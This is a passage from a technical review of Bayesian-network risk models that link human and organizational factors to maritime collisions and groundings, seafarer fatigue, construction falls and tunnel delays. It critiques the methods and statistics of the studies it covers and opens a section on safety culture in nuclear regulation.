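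The physical side of the model is a fault tree for a collision, taken from an earlier EU project on the design of high-speed craft. Trucco and colleagues connected 64 of its basic events to the network, 38 of them human errors and 26 technical failures. Each of these events has its own linking variable, whose states are the possible combinations of the conditions that matter for that event. For an error by the helmsman, the conditions are whether the crew's knowledge is high or low, whether the position is correct, and whether the GPS is working, so the variable has eight states.

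### A question asked in reverse

The fault tree needs the probability that the helmsman makes an error in each of the eight states. Trucco and colleagues did not ask the experts for it. They asked them to suppose that the error had happened, and to judge how likely it was that each state had been present at the time. The answers add up to 100 per cent:

| Crew knowledge | Position | GPS working | GPS out of order |
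|---|---|---|---|
| High | Correct | 5% | 5% |
| High | Incorrect | 10% | 10% |
| Low | Correct | 15% | 15% |
| Low | Incorrect | 15% | 25% |

Bayes' theorem turns these answers into the probabilities that the fault tree needs:

P(error given state) = P(state given error) × P(error) ÷ P(state).

P(error) is the overall probability of the error, which comes from accident statistics or an existing model, and P(state) comes from the network. Suppose that the overall probability is 0.001, that the worst state is present 5 per cent of the time and that the best is present 40 per cent of the time (these three figures are invented). The results are

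worst state: 0.25 × 0.001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.005

best state: 0.05 × 0.001 ÷ 0.40 = 0.000125.

The helmsman is forty times as likely to make an error in the worst state as in the best.

Trucco and colleagues argue that experts are more comfortable and more reliable when judging how conditions change a known probability than when estimating the probability itself. They did not test this, and a later section discusses how accurate such judgements are. The method does have a mathematical advantage, because averaging the results over all eight states always gives the original P(error), so the experts' judgements cannot move the model away from the accident statistics.

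The weakness is that the result depends on P(state) as much as on the experts' answers. In the example, the answers account for a factor of five in the fortyfold difference, and how common the two states are accounts for a factor of eight. An answer of 25 per cent for a state that is present 5 per cent of the time implies that the state makes errors five times as likely, while the same answer for a state that is present 25 per cent of the time implies that it has no effect. The experts therefore had to keep the frequency of each state in mind to answer correctly, and they could easily have rated how dangerous the states are instead.

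The published answers look as if this happened. The right-hand column adds up to 55 per cent, so according to the experts the GPS is out of order in more than half of all helmsman's errors. If a GPS were out of order 1 per cent of the time, a helmsman would have to be about 120 times as likely to make an error without a working GPS as with one. It seems more plausible that the experts were ranking the states by danger. If so, they meant that the worst state is five times as dangerous as the best, and the formula, with the invented frequencies, exaggerates the difference eightfold.

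### Good crews and good regulations

Trucco and colleagues used the model to compare two ways of preventing collisions. One was to improve the crew's characteristics, and the other was to improve both the IMO's regulations and the company's compliance with them. They set each to a good and a bad state and calculated the probability of a collision for all four combinations in two settings. The "Mediterranean Sea" setting had heavy traffic and good weather, and the "North Sea" setting had light traffic and bad weather.

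Better crews reduced the risk far more than better regulation did. Trucco and colleagues describe the difference as an order of magnitude, and it was even larger in the North Sea setting. They report no interaction between the two factors, but also say regulation achieves less when the crew is good. Both can be true if the effects multiply, because the same percentage reduction is smaller in absolute terms when the risk is already low.

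The size of this difference depends largely on the judgement of the six experts. Accident statistics can supply the overall probability of each error, but the estimates of how much that probability changes with the crew or the regulations came only from the experts. The result also depends on how the team drew the network. Crew characteristics influence all twelve basic events in the comparison, while compliance with regulations influences nine. A factor that acts through a longer chain of nodes will also tend to look weaker. Suppose every node is either good or bad, and a bad parent raises the chance of a bad child from 0.3 to 0.7. A change in the parent then shifts the child's probability by 0.4, while a change three arrows away shifts it by only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. Regulators and senior managers are usually several arrows away from any error, so a network like this one can make them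 look unimportant simply because it describes their influence in more steps.

The comparison also treats crew quality as separate from the quality of regulation. But international rules cover the training and certification of seafarers, so part of the benefit attributed to good crews in the model may come from those rules.

Trucco and colleagues ranked the basic events in the fault tree by the share of the collision probability that involves each one. The other ship's failure to keep clear ranks first, because every combination of events that leads to a collision includes it. According to their tables, crew performance influences all 25 critical basic events, apparently including this one. If so, a company that hires better officers also makes the ships around its own safer in the model, and the model overstates the benefit of good crews.

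### An independence assumption that contradicts the network

To bring in information such as the quality of the crew, which Trucco and colleagues call evidence, they extend the formula:

P(error given state and evidence) = P(error given state) × P(evidence given error) ÷ P(evidence).

The last two terms form a correction factor for the evidence. The derivation requires the evidence and the state to be independent, both in general and among cases where the error occurs. Trucco and colleagues present the first condition as a consequence of the second, but it does not follow. General independence is also implausible, since the network is meant to show how crew characteristics and regulations change the chance of each state.

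Suppose the evidence is that the company selects and trains its crews badly. In the helmsman example, this might raise the probability of the worst state from 0.05 to 0.15 and lower that of the best from 0.40 to 0.20. The six other states together have a probability of 0.55 before the change and 0.65 after it, and the formula gives them an average error probability of 0.00127. The new overall probability of an error is

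0.15 × 0.005 + 0.20 × 0.000125 + 0.65 × 0.00127 = 0.0016,

or 1.6 times the original 0.001. No correction factor is necessary, because the poor training acts entirely through the states.

If the independence assumption were true, poor training would not change the probabilities of the states. The correction factor would then be 1, and training would have no effect on the helmsman. An analyst who takes the factor from the network instead gets 1.6. Multiplying each state's error probability by 1.6 and then averaging over the new state probabilities counts the effect of training twice, and raises the overall error probability by a factor of about 2.6.

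It is unclear whether this affected the published results. Trucco and colleagues also describe comparing crews and regulations by changing the probabilities of the states, which is correct, but they do not explain how the correction factor fits in. The factor would be legitimate for evidence of conditions that affect the helmsman directly, such as bad weather, though an extra arrow in the network would represent this effect more clearly.

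The basic events are also not independent, because they share conditions such as crew performance, much as the safeguards of the small chemical plant share one organization. If two errors both depend on the eight states in the helmsman example, the probability that both occur is 2.1 times the product of their average probabilities. For three such errors, the factor is 7.4.

Trucco and colleagues recognize the problem and argue that their method solves it without further calculation, because the network contains the joint probabilities of all the states. The network does contain them, but the analyst still has to calculate the probability of a collision for each combination of states and average the results using those joint probabilities. An analyst who instead passes one average probability per event to the fault tree loses the dependence between events, as happens in the practical version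 of Risk_OMT.

### Fatigue as a node

The network has variables for manning, training and crew performance, but none for fatigue. This may not matter much in the collision model, because watch-keeping failures, such as an officer asleep on the bridge, contribute to only about 0.3 per cent of the collision probability. The omission is serious for groundings. In April 2010 the bulk carrier Shen Neng 1 ran onto the Great Barrier Reef because the chief mate did not change course at the planned position. He had slept for 2.5 of the previous 38.5 hours. The case appears in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on HORIZON, a partly EU-funded research project on fatigue at sea that ended in 2012.

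Akhtar and Utne (2014), in *Human fatigue's effect on the risk of maritime groundings*, made fatigue the central node of a Bayesian network. They adapted the network's structure from a standard scheme for classifying human and organizational causes of accidents. To get its numbers, they recorded which of 63 factors were present in each of 93 investigation reports on groundings, and used the correlations among those factors. In their model, a fatigued operator raises the probability that a large ship on a long voyage runs aground by 23 per cent. Among the factors that top management controls, vessel certification, manning and quality control were the most strongly related to fatigue.

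A companion paper, Akhtar (2014), in *Fatigue at Sea*, describes the data more fully. The reports came from agencies in Norway, Sweden, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, and covered accidents between 1997 and 2012. Akhtar and Utne found fatigue in 41 per cent of them. Inadequate manning was the most important influence in their network and raised the probability of fatigue by more than 30 per cent. Inadequate procedures, which included habits that crews had drifted into, such as navigating without fixing the ship's position, were present in 75 per cent of the reports. Such practices are easy to miss in a network that starts from the assumption that everyone follows the rules, as that of Trucco and colleagues does.

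Fatigue can affect several basic events at once. Akhtar and Utne (2014), in *Common patterns in aggregated accident analysis charts*, traced the chains of causes in fatigue-related accidents. Fan and Yang (2024) summarize that work in *Accident data-driven human fatigue analysis in maritime transport using machine learning*. By their account, fatigue is linked to badly timed decisions, mistakes and poor communication in collisions, and to oversights and officers falling asleep in groundings.

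All 93 reports describe groundings, so correlations among them can't show by themselves how much fatigue raises the chance of a grounding. As with the counts of organizational causes in nuclear events, the missing figure is how common the condition is when nothing goes wrong. If fatigue is present in 41 per cent of groundings, its effect depends on how common it is on comparable watches:

| Share of all watches with a fatigued officer | Risk of grounding when fatigued, relative to rested |
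|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 36% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 0.7 times |

The 23 per cent estimate agrees with the reports if officers are fatigued on about 36 per cent of watches. If they are fatigued on 10 per cent, the true effect is more than twenty times as large as estimated, and if they are fatigued on half, tired officers run aground less often than rested ones. The 41 per cent figure is also uncertain, because studies differ in what they count as fatigue. An earlier British study cited in the CORDIS summary found that fatigue contributed to 82 per cent of groundings between midnight and six in the morning. Fan and Yang cite a figure of 13 per cent for maritime accidents involving human error.

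If the 23 per cent increase is taken at face value, reducing fatigue would prevent few groundings. Even eliminating it would prevent only about 8 per cent of them, if 36 per cent of watches have a fatigued officer. Halving the failure probability of a safeguard that must fail before a ship can ground would prevent half. Akhtar and Utne (2014), in *Modelling the Impact of Human Fatigue on the Risk of Shipping Accidents*, reached a similar conclusion with BORA, the offshore method that turns grades into multipliers. Reducing fatigue and alcohol misuse lowered the risk less than reducing failures of lookouts, watch alarms and radio calls from traffic services on shore.

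They also found that bad scores for fatigue, safety climate and manning affected the risk more than good scores did. BORA's default scale would produce this result even if it were not true of real ships. Moving a factor from average to the worst grade multiplies an error probability by 10, which adds nine times the original value. Moving it from average to the best grade removes only nine tenths of the original value.

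### Schedules, manning and unstable estimates

The watch schedule is the input to a fatigue node that a company can change most easily. On many smaller ships, two officers alternate, each working six hours and resting six (6/6). With three officers, each can work four hours and rest eight (4/8). In Akhtar and Utne's network, a four-watch pattern of eight and four hours caused the least fatigue. But once they took manning into account, the two-watch systems led to less fatigue and fewer groundings. This may be because a crew of a given size has fewer people on each watch if it divides into more watches.

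Akhtar then analysed the same 93 reports with logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. This led to a different recommendation, that a pattern with four rotations a day seemed preferable to twelve hours on and twelve off. Manning also had a much larger role in the regression. The factor for inadequate manning was 7.1 when the equation included only manning and safety climate, and 109 when it included all the variables.

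Akhtar interprets these factors as increases in the probability of fatigue, but logistic regression gives increases in the odds. If the probability of fatigue is 0.3 with adequate manning, multiplying the odds by 7.1 raises the probability to 0.75, two and a half times as high. A factor of 109 could not apply to the probability when fatigue is present in 41 per cent of the cases.

The jump from 7.1 to 109 is a sign that the data can't support so many variables. About 38 reports involved fatigue and the largest equation had some twenty variables, so there were fewer than two cases of fatigue per variable. Several variables also overlap by definition. When a report didn't mention variable working hours, Akhtar inferred them from circumstances that included reduced manning, and the description of efficiency pressure included a lack of staff. Some of the correlation between these factors and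 manning therefore comes from the coding. Akhtar excluded one estimate as unreliable for a related reason, and cautions that the coding was partly subjective and that the findings apply only to long voyages with at least seven crew members.

### Fatigue in simulators and laboratories

An experiment avoids most of these problems, because the researchers decide who works which hours. In the HORIZON project, 90 experienced officers lived for a week as if at sea and stood watches in ship simulators in Sweden and Britain, simulating a coastal tanker's voyage. The researchers assigned them to watches at random. At each handover the staff secretly reset the voyage, so the next officer faced the same stretch of sea as the previous one.

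At the Swedish site, which compared the two schedules, officers on 6/6 slept 162 minutes in each rest period and those on 4/8 slept 211. With two rest periods a day, that is about 5.4 hours against 7. On a sleepiness scale from 1 to 9, the officers on 6/6 rated themselves at 4.6 on average and those on 4/8 at 3.9. Recordings of brain activity showed that at least half of the officers in each of the two 6/6 teams and in one of the 4/8 teams fell asleep on the bridge. That difference between the schedules was not statistically significant.

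The effect on performance was smaller and less consistent. Average reaction times did not differ between the schedules. When the researchers deprived officers of a rest period, the sleepiness of those on 6/6 rose from 4.6 to 6.7 and their reactions slowed by 17 per cent, from 289 to 339 milliseconds. But scores for handling the ship changed little. The officers on 4/8 were slightly better at recording the ship's position, and those on 6/6 did better on one part of a communication task.

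These scores may understate the danger. The officers got better at some tasks with practice during the week, each group was small, and instructors stepped in before any collision or grounding. A sleeping officer may also do no harm for an hour and then miss a critical turn. Still, anyone filling in the table that links fatigue to errors would find clear evidence in HORIZON of more sleepiness, but very little evidence of how many more errors to expect.

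The project's attempt to bridge this gap does not work. CORDIS gives a calculation, based on road accidents, that assumes a 10 per cent chance of an accident for sleepiness scores below 7 and a 50 per cent chance for a score of 8, but it gives no time period for these probabilities. If they applied to a single watch, a ship on a 6/6 watch schedule with two fully alert officers would have an accident every two or three days.

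Guzzetti, Marando and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in higher order cognitive function between four watch keeping schedules*, studied performance on more demanding mental tasks. They kept 27 volunteers in a laboratory for ten days and allowed each 6.5 hours in bed a day. The volunteers on 6/6 split this into four hours in the morning and two and a half in the evening, and they ranked worst on most tasks. On a test of recalling which symbols belonged to which digits, they got 21 per cent wrong, compared with 7 per cent for volunteers who slept at night and worked two four-hour watches a day.

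A threefold difference in errors is much closer to the multipliers in human reliability methods such as SPAR-H than to any difference in HORIZON's ship-handling scores. However, only five people were on the 6/6 schedule. The statistical tests treated their 83 test sessions as separate observations, but sessions with the same person tend to be similar, so the differences look more certain than they are. Most of the volunteers were in their early twenties, and they were not experienced officers. Guzzetti and colleagues also cite an earlier laboratory study that conflicts with HORIZON because it found faster reactions on 4/8 than on 6/6.

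The two experiments measure the effect of fatigue on particular tasks, while Akhtar and Utne's 23 per cent concerns groundings, which usually need more than one failure. The figures can be consistent: if fatigue triples the chance of an error that is involved in 12 per cent of groundings, the number of groundings rises by 24 per cent. An analyst using the experimental results in a PRA would attach them to individual basic events and use the fault tree to calculate the effect on accidents.

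### Why fatigue is easier to measure than management

Researchers can also measure fatigue on working ships. Warsash Maritime Academy's *Investigation of the 8-hours on/8-hours off Seafarer Watch Keeping System* (2016), prepared for the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency, compared 6/6 with eight hours on and eight off (8/8) on five dredgers. Participants worked three weeks on each schedule, with leave in between. Half started on 6/6 and half on 8/8. They kept sleep diaries and rated their sleepiness every two hours, and 28 of the 39 wore wrist sensors that track sleep by recording movement. Participants slept longer and better on 8/8.

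Researchers could not run such a trial on management quality, because they can't randomly assign companies to good and bad managers for three weeks each. Fatigue changes within hours, so each participant provides many observations and can be compared with himself or herself, whereas a company's management may stay much the same for years. Sleep can also be measured physically, without relying on an auditor's opinion. This was useful on the dredgers, where the research team suspected that some participants had tried to make 8/8 look better in their ratings.

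The link between work schedules and sleepiness is understood well enough for software to estimate it. The Warsash team ran a fatigue model that needed only work hours as input, and it also predicted more sleep on the 8/8 schedule. For this part of a Bayesian network, an analyst could fill in the probability table from a tested model instead of asking experts.

Company records are a poorer source. *A Survey Exploring How Watch Officers Manage Effects of Sleep Restrictions* (2023) notes that seafarers tend to falsify their reported work hours. Even accurate records can mislead, because IMO rules require at least 77 hours of rest a week and a 6/6 schedule provides 84 if nothing interrupts it. A ship on 6/6 can therefore score well for compliance with regulations while its officers sleep five and a half hours a day.

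### Networks learned from accident reports

Many maritime researchers now use software to derive the network from accident records instead of relying on experts' guesses, but the records have gaps. Fan and Yang started with 82,909 records from the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, covering 1995 to early 2022. Only 310 contained an investigation of fatigue, and 104 remained after they removed duplicates and cases without a result. They used a statistical method to narrow a list of 23 factors to five useful ones: light, type of accident, type of area, visibility and damage to the ship.

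In the resulting network, the probability that fatigue contributed to an accident is 33 per cent overall, 9 per cent in daylight, 39 per cent at night and 67 per cent at twilight. It is 54 per cent for groundings and 6 per cent for accidents in which someone is seriously injured or killed. Fan and Yang reasonably suggest that authorities could use such figures to decide which accidents to examine more closely for fatigue. But the network has no variables for the officers' sleep, watch schedule or manning, and some of the variables it does have, such as damage to the ship, come after the fatigue and so can't have caused it. The network predicts whether an investigation will find that fatigue contributed to an accident, so a company can't use it to estimate how much a third watch officer would reduce its risk.

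Investigators examined fatigue in fewer than one in 250 of the original records, presumably where they already suspected it, so the percentages may not hold for accidents in general. Fan and Yang tested the network on a real case, a passenger vessel that touched bottom in October 2022. The network gave a probability close to zero that fatigue had contributed, and the investigators had ruled it out. But answering "no fatigue" every time would also have passed this test, and would have been right in about two thirds of the other cases.

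Other networks include more information about people. *Incorporation of human factors into maritime accident analysis* derives the frequencies of risk factors from accident reports that researchers coded by hand, and relates human factors to different types of accident. *Dynamic risk modelling of maritime accidents based on HFACS-PV and Bayesian Networks* uses reports on accidents in the Dover Strait from 2004 to 2020. Such networks can show which factors are more associated with groundings than with collisions, but without records of safe voyages they can't show which factors make either more likely.

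Coding reports by hand is slow, and the reports follow no standard format. Tirunagari (2015), in *Data Mining of Causal Relations from Text*, tried to extract causes from British reports automatically, using the methods of the time. Judged against human readers, the better of two approaches scored 65 per cent on a measure that combines the share of causes it found with the share of its findings that were correct. Better software can make this step faster and more accurate, but the reports will still cover only accidents.

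Using only accident data can also distort the relations between causes. In a hypothetical fleet, officers are fatigued on 20 per cent of voyages and procedures are poor on 20 per cent, and the two are unrelated. The probability of a grounding is 0.0001 on a voyage with neither problem, and each problem adds 0.0009. Officers were fatigued in 71 per cent of the groundings with good procedures but only 32 per cent of those with poor ones. A network learned from these groundings would therefore show poor procedures protecting officers from fatigue. This happens because poor procedures can often account for a grounding without fatigue.

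The distortion depends on how the causes combine. If each problem multiplied the risk by ten, and both together by a hundred, fatigue would be present in 71 per cent of groundings whatever the procedures, and the data would correctly show no relation between fatigue and procedures. Human reliability specialists have not settled whether to add or multiply the effects of bad conditions, and they can't settle it from accident reports. Akhtar and Utne's network could be distorted in the same way, because its links come from correlations within groundings.

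The remedy is to collect data on ships that did not have accidents. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Key Factors for Long-Term Vessel Incident Risk Prediction*, used records of 131,652 vessels from 2015 to 2023 to predict each vessel's risk level in the following year. They drew their factors from up to five years of history, including earlier incidents, faults found by port inspectors, detentions in port, and the records of the managing company and the flag state. Since the data include vessels with and without incidents, an analyst can compare how often poorly managed and well-managed ships have incidents.

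A company with a bad record may also run older ships on harder routes, so a link between its record and later incidents does not prove that better management would have prevented them. But the link provides frequencies missing from accident reports, and it could replace some expert judgements about companies and regulators in a network like that of Trucco and colleagues. It can't yet do the same for fatigue, because Chen and colleagues' data do not include human factors such as fatigue and distraction, which they note are hard to record precisely as they occur. Wrist sensors worn by crews on a random sample of ships would show how common fatigue is on ordinary voyages, provided that accident investigators judged fatigue by the same standard.

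## Construction models: one project, many crews and changing conditions

A construction project brings together an owner, a designer, a main contractor and many subcontractors for one job, and the organization dissolves when the job is done. An analyst therefore has no long record to learn from, as there would be for a shipping company or a platform operator. Crews also change with each stage of the work, and an audit every second year, which some offshore companies carry out, could miss the whole project. The hazards move as the building goes up, so an edge that was open last week may now be a finished floor, with a new open edge one storey higher. *Dynamic Fall Risk Assessment Framework for Construction Workers* (2021) criticizes the usual way of assessing fall risk, in-person observation by safety experts, as slow and static. Its framework combines computer vision with a Bayesian network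 that changes over time.

### Falls from steel frames

In Taiwan, falls rose to 67 per cent of accidents at steel construction sites in the decade to 2010. *Bayesian-network-based fall risk evaluation of steel construction projects by fault tree transformation* (Leu and Chang, 2015) starts with three fault trees, one each for falls from beams, columns and decks. Each tree leads from the fall through tasks such as hoisting a beam, and unsafe acts such as not hooking on a safety belt, to root causes in management. The four root causes are insufficient safety training, poor management of the site environment, improper safety planning, and inadequate safety management.

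Leu and Chang then turned the trees into a Bayesian network. Where the same event appeared more than once, they merged the copies into one node, so that poor training, for example, can raise the risk in several places at once. They also added arrows where experts saw further connections. Twenty-two specialists with an average of 18 years' experience answered 136 questions, rating how strongly each cause affects its consequences on a scale from 1 to 5. Software converted the scores into conditional probability tables. To apply the network to a site, an assessor fills in a checklist for each root cause. The more problems they mark, the higher the probability that the root cause is in a bad state.

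Leu and Chang tried this on six building projects and obtained fall risks between 46 and 86 per cent. These percentages do not refer to any period or number of workers, so an analyst could use them only to rank the sites, not as accident probabilities in a PRA. The ranking matched the order of the sites' safety inspection scores, except that third and fourth place were swapped. Chance would produce agreement this close less than one time in a hundred. But the inputs to the network also came from inspecting the sites, so the match mostly shows that two inspections agreed, and nobody compared the ranking with the number of falls.

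Leu and Chang also report that a Wilcoxon rank-sum test found no difference between the two rankings, but the test could not have found one. It checks whether one set of numbers tends to be larger than another, and any two rankings of six projects contain the same numbers, 1 to 6. The result would have been the same even if the network had ranked the projects in exactly the wrong order.

Among the root causes, safety management and training had the most influence on falls. This ranking comes largely from the specialists' scores, so a site manager who already trusts those specialists learns little from it.

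### Safe behaviour as the outcome

The final outcome in other networks is workers' behaviour, one step before the accident. Jitwasinkul and Hadikusumo (2011), in *Identification of important organisational factors influencing safety work behaviours in construction projects*, identified seven factors that matter in Thai construction: communication, culture, management commitment, leadership, organizational learning, empowerment and rewards. According to the literature review in *Exploring the Impact of Unsafe Behaviors on Building Construction Accidents*, Jitwasinkul and colleagues later used a Bayesian network to study how organizational factors affect safe behaviour in the Thai industry. Jasmine, Moch and Syaifullah (2019), in *Evaluation of Influence Organizational Factors and Psychological Factors for Safe Work Behavior*, used a Bayesian network for projects in Jakarta and included psychological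 as well as organizational factors.

Comparing the two kinds of factor only by their direct effects would understate the role of management, because managers can also influence behaviour through what workers know and believe. Suppose that management affects behaviour only through workers' attitudes to safety, and that better management raises the share of workers with a good attitude from 40 to 80 per cent. If those workers behave safely 90 per cent of the time, and the rest 50 per cent, better management raises the share of safe behaviour from 66 to 82 per cent. A company deciding what to spend on management needs to know this total effect. *A hybrid BN-HFACS model for predicting safety performance in construction projects* (Xia, Zou and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to providing it, with a network that arranges 18 organizational, environmental and human factors in five levels and calculates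 their total influence on a project's safety performance.

A PRA also needs an estimate of how much more likely accidents are when people behave unsafely. A network that only predicts workers' behaviour cannot provide it. If unsafe behaviour makes a fall five times as likely, the improvement in safe behaviour from 66 to 82 per cent prevents 27 per cent of falls. If unsafe behaviour makes a fall fifty times as likely, the same improvement prevents 44 per cent.

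### A tunnel with one hidden variable

*Probabilistic assessment of tunnel construction performance based on data* (Špačková, Šejnoha and Straub, 2013) forecasts how long a tunnel will take to dig. It uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same small network for each step of a process and joins the copies in a chain. The example is a 480-metre access tunnel for a metro line in the Czech Republic, divided into 96 segments of 5 metres.

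In each segment, the ground and the tunnel's cross-section determine the construction method. The method and a variable called the human factor determine the probabilities of different digging times. The ground and the human factor determine the chance of an extraordinary event, such as a collapse or a flood, that stops work for more than 15 days. The network adds up the digging times, then adds the delays from these events.

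The human factor represents the quality of design and planning, the organization of the work, and other influences common to the whole project. Nobody observes it directly. It can be favourable, neutral or unfavourable, each with an initial probability of one third, and its state is the same in all 96 segments. Compared with the neutral state, the unfavourable state makes ordinary digging take 10 per cent longer and doubles the frequency of collapses. The favourable state reduces digging time by 10 per cent and halves the frequency of collapses.

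| Human factor | Collapses per km, in the most common ground | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 0.060 | 218 days |
| Neutral | 0.030 | 197 days |
| Favourable | 0.015 | 177 days |
| Unknown | 0.035 | 197 days |

### Why delays and collapses cluster

If the segments were independent, slow ones would tend to cancel out fast ones. With the inputs that Špačková and colleagues chose, this kind of variation gives the total digging time a standard deviation of about 15 days. The human factor does not cancel out, because it slows or speeds up every segment together. The expected digging time is 195 days without collapses, so a shift of 10 per cent up, 10 per cent down or none at all, each equally likely, has a standard deviation of

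195 × 0.1 × √(2/3) = 16 days.

The two sources together give √(15² + 16²) = 22 days, the figure Špačková and colleagues report before allowing for collapses. In a tunnel four times as long, the independent part would double to 30 days, while the shared part would quadruple to 64.

A forecast that leaves out the shared part can be far too precise. Špačková and Straub (2011), in *Probabilistic risk assessment of excavation performance in tunnel projects using Bayesian networks*, applied a forerunner of the model to part of a road tunnel in South Korea. They first reproduced an established simulation that had no variable for quality, and got 191 days with a standard deviation of 3, compared with the simulation's 195 days and 3.4. A standard deviation of less than 2 per cent of the forecast is hard to believe in an industry where, according to a study they cite, tunnels and bridges cost on average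 34 per cent more than the original estimate. The match confirms that the network calculates correctly, but not that either forecast was right.

Collapses cluster for the same reason. After one collapse in the most common ground, the probability that the human factor is unfavourable rises from 0.33 to

0.060 ÷ (0.060 + 0.030 + 0.015) = 0.57,

and the expected rate of further collapses rises from 0.035 to 0.045 per kilometre. This increase of 29 per cent is small compared with the small chemical plant, where one failed safeguard tripled the chance that the next would fail. The difference arises because the best and worst projects differ by a factor of four in the tunnel model, while good and poor organizations differed by a factor of fifteen in the plant.

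Real collapses can also cluster because of the ground. In another tunnel that Špačková and colleagues studied, two collapses in a short section of one tube delayed the project by about a year. The contractor may have managed the work badly, but the rock above that section was also thin, wet and broken.

### Revising the forecast as the work proceeds

Because the human factor is the same throughout the tunnel, progress in the first segments helps predict progress in the last ones. As a simplified example, with round figures close to the model's, suppose the first 150 metres are expected to take 36 days in a favourable project, 40 in a neutral one and 44 in an unfavourable one, each with a standard deviation of 4 days. The remaining 330 metres are expected to take 135, 150 or 165 days respectively, so the initial forecast for them is 150 days.

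The crew finishes the first stretch in 36 days. If the times follow a normal distribution, the likelihoods of this result in the three states are in the proportion 1 to 0.61 to 0.14. The states were equally probable before, so dividing each number by the total of 1.75 gives their new probabilities: 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The new forecast for the rest of the tunnel is

0.57 × 135 + 0.35 × 150 + 0.08 × 165 = 143 days.

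The crew is four days ahead, and the model cuts its forecast for the remaining work by another seven days, from 150 to 143. Without a shared variable, the forecast would stay at 150 days. If the crew were assumed to keep its full 10 per cent lead, the forecast would be 135 days.

In the real case, Špačková and colleagues first forecast 197 days with a standard deviation of 38. After the first 150 metres, which took 45 days without a collapse, they revised the forecast to 190 days with a standard deviation of 28. Only part of this change came from the human factor. The crew had also learned where the ground changed, and the new forecast used revised digging times for each construction method. Most of the gain in precision would have come anyway, because the finished third of the tunnel could no longer cause delays. By a rough calculation, that alone would have reduced the standard deviation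 to about 32 days.

The same update also changes the estimated risk of collapse. In the simplified example, the expected collapse rate in the most common ground falls from 0.035 to 0.024 per kilometre only because the crew was fast. This is reasonable if good planning makes a project both faster and safer. But a crew can also gain time by delaying wall support or rushing inspections, in which case fast progress should raise the estimate. Špačková and colleagues assumed that speed and safety go together when they made both depend on one variable. A model with separate variables for speed and care could allow for either possibility, but would require an estimate of how the two are related.

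A fixed human factor is also a poor fit for a site where crews change. During the first segments, slightly slow progress raised the probability of the unfavourable state, and fast progress over the last 200 metres raised the probability of the favourable one. Špačková and colleagues conclude that a model with a different human factor for each construction method might be more accurate. The model could also let the state change between segments. If each segment had a 2 per cent chance of starting a new, unrelated state, the probability that the original state had lasted for 30 segments would be 0.98³⁰ = 0.55, so older evidence would gradually count for less.

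### The evidence behind the tunnel model

The digging times are better supported by evidence than most numbers in this field. Špačková and colleagues analysed the daily progress of three Czech tunnels and separated normal work from small disturbances that delayed work by a few days. They write that most experts would estimate only the time for normal work, an estimate more than 10 per cent too short.

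However, the researchers assumed the effect of the human factor. They explain that progress records alone cannot reveal it, because it is the difference between how a project performed and what planners expected. They found that digging times in the same ground were uncorrelated at distances of more than about 5 metres. This does not rule out a shared factor, because the calculation compares each segment with the average for its own tunnel, which already includes any problem that slows the whole tunnel. Finding such a problem would require records from many tunnels, along with the estimates made before work began.

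Collapse rates are even less certain. Tunnel engineers know roughly how many kilometres crews have dug, but many collapses go unreported. Špačková and colleagues estimated a rate of at least 0.011 collapses per kilometre from worldwide data and 0.31 from Czech records, which is almost thirty times as high. None of the Czech collapses appeared in the international databases. A comparison they cite found 0.29 per kilometre for Czech road and railway tunnels and 0.023 for Austrian ones. Differences in ground, management and reporting could all contribute to the gap, and the figures do not separate their effects.

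For the metro tunnel they chose rates near the bottom of this range, because the tunnel was narrow and the ground was fairly good. These rates gave a 1.6 per cent chance of at least one collapse. This added only 2 days to the expected duration but raised the standard deviation from 22 to 38 days, so the least reliable input accounted for most of the uncertainty in the forecast. With the Czech average, the chance of a collapse would have been about 14 per cent. The tunnel had no collapse, which was the likely outcome at either rate.

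Špačková and colleagues published average digging times that imply the tunnel took about 194 days, close to the first forecast of 197. This was not an independent test, because they had set the model's inputs using records from three tunnels, including this one. Even an independent test on one project would be weak evidence, because the forecast has a standard deviation of 38 days. They recommend recording every extraordinary event in a clearly defined sample, such as all tunnels of one type in one region and period, to allow better estimates of collapse rates.

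### Newer networks and their tests

*Analysis of collapse risks under cut and cover method*, which deals with tunnels that crews build in an open trench and then cover, argues for a static network rather than a dynamic one. It gives three reasons: collapses are rare, records over time are hard to obtain, and the risk depends mainly on the current state of the work. The first two reasons are sound, since the tunnel model also had to assume the effect of its most important hidden variable. If the third were true, early progress would not help predict later risk, but it probably does if the same designer and contractor remain responsible.

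Newer work tries to replace experts' scores with data. *Data-driven Bayesian networks for risk scenario mapping of Falls from height accidents* (2025) uses a network to study how the risk factors in falls depend on each other, which methods such as random forests do not represent even when they pick out good predictors. *ConstructCIE* (2026) provides a dataset for extracting causes from written accident reports. It sorts the causes into seven groups, one of which covers managerial factors, so researchers could use it to fill the organizational nodes that Leu and Chang had to fill with specialists' opinions.

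That group is defined very broadly, however. It includes any organizational or supervisory deficiency that allowed unsafe conditions or behaviour to exist, and someone looking back at an accident can nearly always find one. Like the maritime reports, these reports cover only accidents.

The clearest test against real accidents comes from railways. *Data-driven risk assessment framework for railway operation accidents* (2026) describes a network whose factors include policy, training and maintenance. The network assigned 26 of 29 accidents to the correct one of three severity classes, whereas always choosing the most common class would have been correct for 14. The researchers also raised the probability of individual factors to see whether the predicted severity responded as it should, but this only checks that the network behaves as they designed it. The classification test covers only the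 severity of accidents that have already happened. A construction network could pass the same test and still be unable to predict which of two sites is more likely to have an accident next month.

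## Safety culture as a variable: definition, measurement and link to accidents

Accident investigators often blame an organization's safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in practice. This is broader than the training, manning and time pressure in the models described so far. To include it in a PRA, an analyst needs a way to measure it and an estimate of how much more often things fail where it is weak. In 2002 Sorensen told an advisory committee of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, that many people believed safety culture was important, but that evidence for this was easier to find in the chemical industry than in nuclear power.

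### Two lists from one regulator

The NRC has changed its view of what the variable is. *Organizational Factors in PRA* (Peters, Morrow and colleagues, 2019) compares two of the NRC's lists. The 1999 list has twenty organizational factors under five headings: culture, communications, decision making, administrative knowledge and human resource administration. Safety culture is one of the twenty, alongside factors such as time urgency, centralization, resource allocation and personnel selection. In the 2014 list, safety culture is the whole framework, and the ten items are its traits, such as a questioning attitude, personal accountability and a respectful work environment.

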